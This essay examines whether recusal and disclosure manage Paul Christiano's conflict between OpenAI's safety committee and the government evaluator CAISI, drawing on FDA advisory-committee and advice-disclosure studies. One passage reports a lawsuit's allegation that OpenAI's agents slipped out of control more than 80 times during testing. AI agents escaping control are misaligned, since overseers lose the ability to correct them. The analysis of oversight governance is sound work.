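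In the introduction to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta shows that the danger is urgent by quoting a warning of "a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration in AI capabilities leads to catastrophic" loss of control. The full quotation matches Christiano's September statement word for word, but Bonta attributes it to "current and former employees of OpenAI" and doesn't name Christiano there. Christiano is a former employee, but when he wrote the sentence he was also a director of one of the two defendants.

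Altman feared something very similar in 2023, when Toner's paper came out during a federal investigation. Christiano's sentence probably does OpenAI little legal harm, because it describes a risk from AI in general and not anything the company did. But any lawyer defending the Foundation would prefer its directors to stop publishing such sentences. That would be ordinary legal advice, but it would make a safety director quieter when the public most needs to hear from him.

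The suit also bears on Christiano's own standard that people should judge AI developers by what outsiders can verify. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of all the incidents. He claims that it answered his subpoenas with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) had drawn a similar lesson from the dismissals in October, that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

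The committee doesn't appear to have responded to the lawsuit or published anything from its oversight of the Hugging Face investigation. Bonta treats the Foundation and the company as one in his opening paragraphs, so it is unclear from them what he thinks the Foundation's directors did wrong. The directors have good legal reasons not to discuss the case, but they can still press the company to give Bonta a full list of incidents. Christiano could do that privately, from inside the committee.

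## How well recusal works and what could replace it

Nobody appears to have studied whether recusal protects the judgement of AI company directors or government AI testers. There are few such people, and they mostly work in private. The best available evidence comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside experts for advice before approving a drug, and many of those experts consult for drug companies or own shares in them. The FDA publishes its meeting transcripts, so researchers can compare members' financial ties with their votes.

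### Votes on drug committees

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reviews the transcripts of 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict.

The FDA usually just had an official read these conflicts aloud. It recused committee members 22 times, about 1% of their appearances at meetings, and restricted what people could do in roughly another 1% of cases, usually by taking away their vote. The transcripts give reasons for only four of the 22 recusals. One of those four members had invented a competing product. He stepped down from the committee for that meeting and lost his vote, but he disclosed his conflict and gave a presentation in the public session, so he could still argue his case to the voting members.

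To see whether conflicts changed decisions, the researchers recounted the votes from 76 meetings at which a committee had voted yes or no on a drug, leaving out the conflicted members. The margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at eight, typically shifting by about three votes, but the winning side never changed.

Supporters of the FDA took this as proof that its conflict rules worked, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. Recusal can't have contributed much, because the FDA hardly used it. A better argument is that the FDA may have kept out people with serious ties to a drug's maker when it chose panel members, which Lurie's team thought possible.

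The recount is also limited because it removes a member's vote but not what he said in the discussion, which may have persuaded others. The researchers tested for this by checking whether committees with more conflicts voted more favourably. They found no link, but their sample was small.

A 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which fell outside the study, shows that conflicts of interest can change the outcome of a vote. Voters who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for those without conflicts. Without the paid consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

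A typical FDA committee had nine members and four voting consultants, so one person's vote rarely decided the outcome. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee appears to have five members, so one biased vote would matter much more there.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members over 15 years. Members whose only financial ties were to the drug's maker had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for the drug, compared with members without ties. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no clear difference. Members who had served on advisory boards only for the maker had almost five times the odds of members without ties. If members without ties backed a drug 60% of the time, those figures would mean about 69% for members tied only to its maker and 88% for the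 maker's advisory board members.

An expert who works for several competing firms has less reason to favour any one of them. Kolter's and D'Angelo's ties therefore seem a little less worrying, since their companies, Gray Swan and Quora, each deal with more than one AI developer. Christiano's only known current tie of this kind is to OpenAI. If CAISI let him evaluate OpenAI's models, he would be in much the same position as the advisory board members, so this study is the best evidence that his recusal from those evaluations is worthwhile.

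It is still only a correlation. Drug companies presumably invite scientists who already think well of their products, so some of the difference may have existed before anyone joined an advisory board.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, another study of FDA drug committees, found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with conflicts under a broader definition were less likely to. It found stronger evidence that members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, drove their votes. Because the direction of the effect depends on which ties are counted, it is hard to defend a rule that treats every tie as disqualifying.

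### When advisers disclose a conflict

The Foundation's footnote promises a recusal and discloses Christiano's other job. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse.

In one experiment, 147 students played a guessing game with jars of coins. Some acted as advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others acted as estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Each estimator received an adviser's written suggestion before guessing, and earned more for an accurate guess.

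In one version of the game, the adviser also earned more if the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two, the adviser earned more if the estimator guessed too high, but the estimator knew this in only one of them.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16, according to Cain's doctoral thesis, which has the same title as the article. Estimators seemed to discount advice somewhat more when the conflict was disclosed, but not enough to offset the extra bias. Their average error was $5.14 when the conflict was hidden and $6.69 when it was disclosed.

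The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice. Advisers may also feel less guilty about giving biased advice to someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in later experiments.

Players in the coin game tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion could push a guess closer to the truth. Cain repeated the test with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people judged more accurately. The average suggestion was about $204,000 without a conflict, $236,000 with a hidden conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. This time each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, which gave advisers some reason to protect their reputations, but they still gave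 more biased advice when their conflict was disclosed.

Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, ran the coin game online and got similar results for estimators. He gave them the average suggestions from the 2005 experiment, so he tested whether people can correct for biased advice but not whether disclosure makes advisers more biased. His most useful finding was that access to an unbiased adviser improved people's guesses more than anything else he tried. Disclosure helped when such an adviser was also available.

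Other researchers have defended disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed three sets of experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers had reputations to protect, faced penalties or worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. They objected that the experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In one, the adviser lost money every time an investor asked for a penalty after bad advice, but in real life it is often impossible to tell whether advice was biased or just turned out badly.

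Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the objection seems right, and it applies strongly to AI safety. If Christiano advised CAISI that a proposed test was too strict, nobody could easily show that he was wrong, let alone that OpenAI had influenced him, and he might not know himself whether it had. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also found that disclosure can make matters worse when advisers have a reputation to protect, and suggested that it may be unnecessary when they compete for clients, which government advisers don't do.

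### How far the evidence applies to Christiano

None of these studies tests recusal. The voting studies mostly cover people whom the FDA allowed to take part. The experiments cover people who disclosed a conflict and then gave advice, whereas a recused adviser gives no advice on the matter and so can't exaggerate it.

The experiments are more relevant to the work that Christiano's recusal still allows. On a narrow reading, he may still advise CAISI on testing standards, and everyone there knows about his seat on the Foundation's board. He might feel freer to push his own view on standards because he has given up evaluations and disclosed his other post, an effect known as moral licensing. He might equally be too hard on OpenAI to prove that he is independent. The experiments don't show which is more likely, because their conflicted advisers could gain only by pushing guesses upwards.

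His colleagues' reactions may matter as much as his own. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people felt more pressure to follow an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, because ignoring the advice would look like an accusation. They felt less pressure when they could reject the advice without the adviser knowing. CAISI could let staff decide in his absence whether to follow his suggestions, and not tell him what they decided.

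The settings also differ greatly. The students played for a few dollars and had no careers at stake. The drug experts' conflicts were about money, while Christiano's is mainly about duty, and the FDA studies provide little evidence about people who owe loyalty to two organisations. His strong published views on AI risk raise another issue. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, an early examination of the FDA's committees, called this "intellectual bias" and treated it separately from financial conflicts. Recusal is a poor remedy for it, since both bodies presumably want him partly for his views.

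### Remedies that let him keep both posts

Most remedies address one particular weakness of a recusal. The table includes resignation for comparison.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scope | Outsiders can't tell which matters the recusal covers | A few hours of a lawyer's time | No check that he keeps to it |
| Named screening official | He judges his own conflicts and may see files he shouldn't | Staff time for every new project | Informal conversations |
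| Public recusal log | Outsiders have to trust that he steps aside | May reveal what CAISI is testing | Anything nobody records |
| Waiver with reasons | Officials let him take part without explaining why | Waivers can become routine | The conflict itself |
| Cooling-off period | Loyalties and secrets outlast a job | Experts wait or turn jobs down | Friendships and settled views |
| Independent committee staff | The committee relies on an expert who may have to step out | Salaries for scarce specialists | His influence at CAISI |
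| Giving up one post | He owes duties to two bodies | One body loses him | Contacts and memory |

**A published scope** would settle the ambiguities in the Foundation's footnote with very little effort. The FDA's experience suggests that the wording matters. For meetings on specific products, the FDA began telling committee members in January 2002 to disclose what kind of conflict they had, how much money it involved and whether the company was the drug's maker or a competitor. Members soon did so at least 94% of the time. But the FDA didn't ask them to name the competitor, and the share of disclosures that named one fell from 54% to 1%. The rate of recusals hardly changed.

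CAISI should therefore write the scope itself and address specific hard cases, because a longer paraphrase of "OpenAI-related matters" would add nothing. The scope could state, for example, whether Christiano may work on a standard that would bind only the few companies that build frontier models.

A named screening official would look at each new project before Christiano did, decide whether he could join it, and block his access to the relevant folders if he couldn't. FDA committee members had to declare their conflicts on a form before every meeting, including any financial interests they were still negotiating. That is a good model because conflicts change, so a single statement from September 2026 soon goes out of date.

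The official would need some technical help, so an ethics lawyer could share the job with a test designer who had never reported to Christiano. The form should also cover organisations he helps run and their funders. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has given less attention to committee members whose organisations take drug company money than to its scientists' own conflicts. A Foundation grant to the Alignment Research Center would create this kind of indirect tie.

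The Safety and Security Committee needs a similar official, preferably a lawyer who doesn't work for the company. It could also copy the FDA's practice of reading conflicts aloud at the start of a meeting. An official did this at 220 of the 221 meetings, so it is practical even for part-time members.

**A public recusal log** would show when Christiano stepped aside and from what. CAISI tests some models before release, so it couldn't always name them immediately, but it could delay entries by a few months or use general descriptions such as "evaluation of a frontier model". Each entry should give the reason for the recusal, which the FDA's transcripts usually omitted. A log would also let researchers study recusal directly, which they can't do while the records are private.

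A recusal log wouldn't record a conversation over lunch, and a long list of recusals might create false confidence. But if the log showed 30 recusals from evaluations and none from standards work, outsiders would at least know which interpretation of the recusal rules CAISI had adopted.

**A waiver with reasons** lets a member take part despite a conflict when recusal would waste expertise the government needs. The FDA regularly granted waivers to committee members, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*. Waivers risk becoming automatic. Before 2002, the official at an FDA meeting typically announced that a member had a waiver and said nothing more about the conflict.

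A waiver might let Christiano work on standards, where his knowledge of both testing and companies would be especially useful, but the Foundation's stake in OpenAI would make the waiver hard to justify. FDA rules automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in a company that a meeting was likely to affect, and the Foundation's stake is more than a million times that. Christiano doesn't own the stake, so the comparison greatly exaggerates his temptation. Still, if an official tried and failed to explain in writing why the conflict was acceptable, that would show CAISI that he shouldn't be doing the work.

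**A cooling-off period** could apply before he joined the Foundation's board or after he left it. A gap before joining would have let his knowledge of rivals' models become outdated, since developers often replace their models within months. It would have done much less about his friendships with former colleagues. It would also have kept him off the committee during a period that he considers unusually dangerous, which is a serious drawback if he is right.

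The federal impartiality rule already provides roughly a year's protection after he leaves the board, but only for matters with specific parties. CAISI could apply the same protection to standards that mainly affect frontier developers. This would have little downside unless he left OpenAI to do exactly that work.

**Independent staff** would help the committee more than CAISI. If Christiano stepped out of a discussion about a CAISI report, technical staff who answered to the Foundation could still explain the report to the other members. They could also question OpenAI's experts between meetings, which part-time directors can rarely do. The embedded assessors can do some of this, but OpenAI controls much of their access.

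Robertson's results support this remedy, since the other members would get advice from someone without the same conflict. He also found that people judged their own need for unbiased advice poorly, so the committee shouldn't wait until it feels unsure to seek advice. It could require a written second opinion before any vote on a model that CAISI has tested. The Foundation can easily afford a few salaries, but finding staff without ties to OpenAI or its rivals would be much harder, and some candidates would have to turn down better-paid jobs at AI companies.

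### The case for sharing scarce experts

People who defend dual roles usually begin by pointing out how few experts there are. Anyone who can judge a frontier model's safety tests has probably worked for an AI company, tested its models or trained with people who do. The FDA had a similar problem in the 1990s. Financial conflicts were affecting its ability to use its committees, so its commissioner, David Kessler, asked for advice.

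Recusal can also leave a committee without the expertise it most needs. Lurie and colleagues mention a meeting about whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart and blood vessels. No cardiologist took part, partly because the only one on the committee had a conflict. A strict recusal rule could also deprive OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee of needed expertise, since it has only two AI researchers.

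Pham-Kanter similarly told Relias Media that "we will lose some good along with the bad" if regulators simply add up financial ties. The same article gives the opposing view, that experts should step aside whenever a decision involves a company they have ties to, because the public expects it.

The shortage may be less severe than those who cite it suggest. Seven of the FDA's 16 committees kept conflicts to at most 20% of appearances, and Lurie's team concluded that an agency could assemble largely independent committees if it tried hard enough. But medicine has far more specialists than AI safety, so this is only mildly encouraging for CAISI.

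The other argument for dual roles is that they let knowledge pass between institutions. Christiano can tell the committee how a government evaluator reads a company's safety claims, and help officials understand how a company decides to release a model. Officials who have never seen such a decision might write rules that look strict but are easy to satisfy.

But he can bring most of that knowledge from one job to the next without holding both at once. He already knew how to design and interpret evaluations when he joined the board. Staying at CAISI would give him current information, but he can't lawfully pass on the most valuable part, such as a rival's test results. The argument is therefore a good reason to let experts move between government and companies, but a much weaker one for letting them serve both at the same time.

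### What the government loses

The same shortage of experts can be an argument against the arrangement. If very few people can evaluate frontier models, CAISI can hardly spare one of them from its evaluations, but Christiano has given up that work. He gives OpenAI's models his full attention as a committee member and can help the government only with its other work.

One defense of the arrangement is that CAISI might otherwise have lost him altogether, and a part-time adviser with limits is better than none. That may be true, but it assumes he would have chosen OpenAI over CAISI. In 2024 he gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust to work for the government, and nobody has said what he would have done if CAISI had made him choose this time.

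The other concern is informal influence. The FDA committee member who stepped aside and then addressed the same meeting did so in public, but Christiano might influence an evaluation at CAISI by suggesting a research paper or looking surprised at a result, and neither would appear in any record.

Resignation would not stop all of this, since former colleagues still talk to each other, but it would change his standing. A former adviser has no access to shared folders or staff meetings, and an evaluator who asks for his help knows she is consulting someone outside the government. She may also find it easier to ignore his advice.

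### Which post he could give up

If Christiano had to leave one organisation, leaving CAISI would probably do less harm. His recusal already keeps him out of model evaluations, and section 208 may also keep him from working on many standards, which reduces what the agency would lose if he resigned. He could still give general advice on AI risk in public, where everyone would know about his position at OpenAI.

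If he left the Foundation, he could soon go back to testing models from OpenAI's rivals for CAISI, and after about a year he might be able to test OpenAI's own. But the Safety and Security Committee would lose one of its two AI researchers, and unless the Foundation found a replacement, it would have fewer than the two directors from outside the company's board that Delaware requires.

Whether CAISI should keep him depends on what he does there now. If he spends most of his time on work that no recusal touches, such as explaining loss-of-control risks to officials, the agency may reasonably decide to keep him and pay for proper screening. If testing models was most of his job, recusal leaves him little to do.
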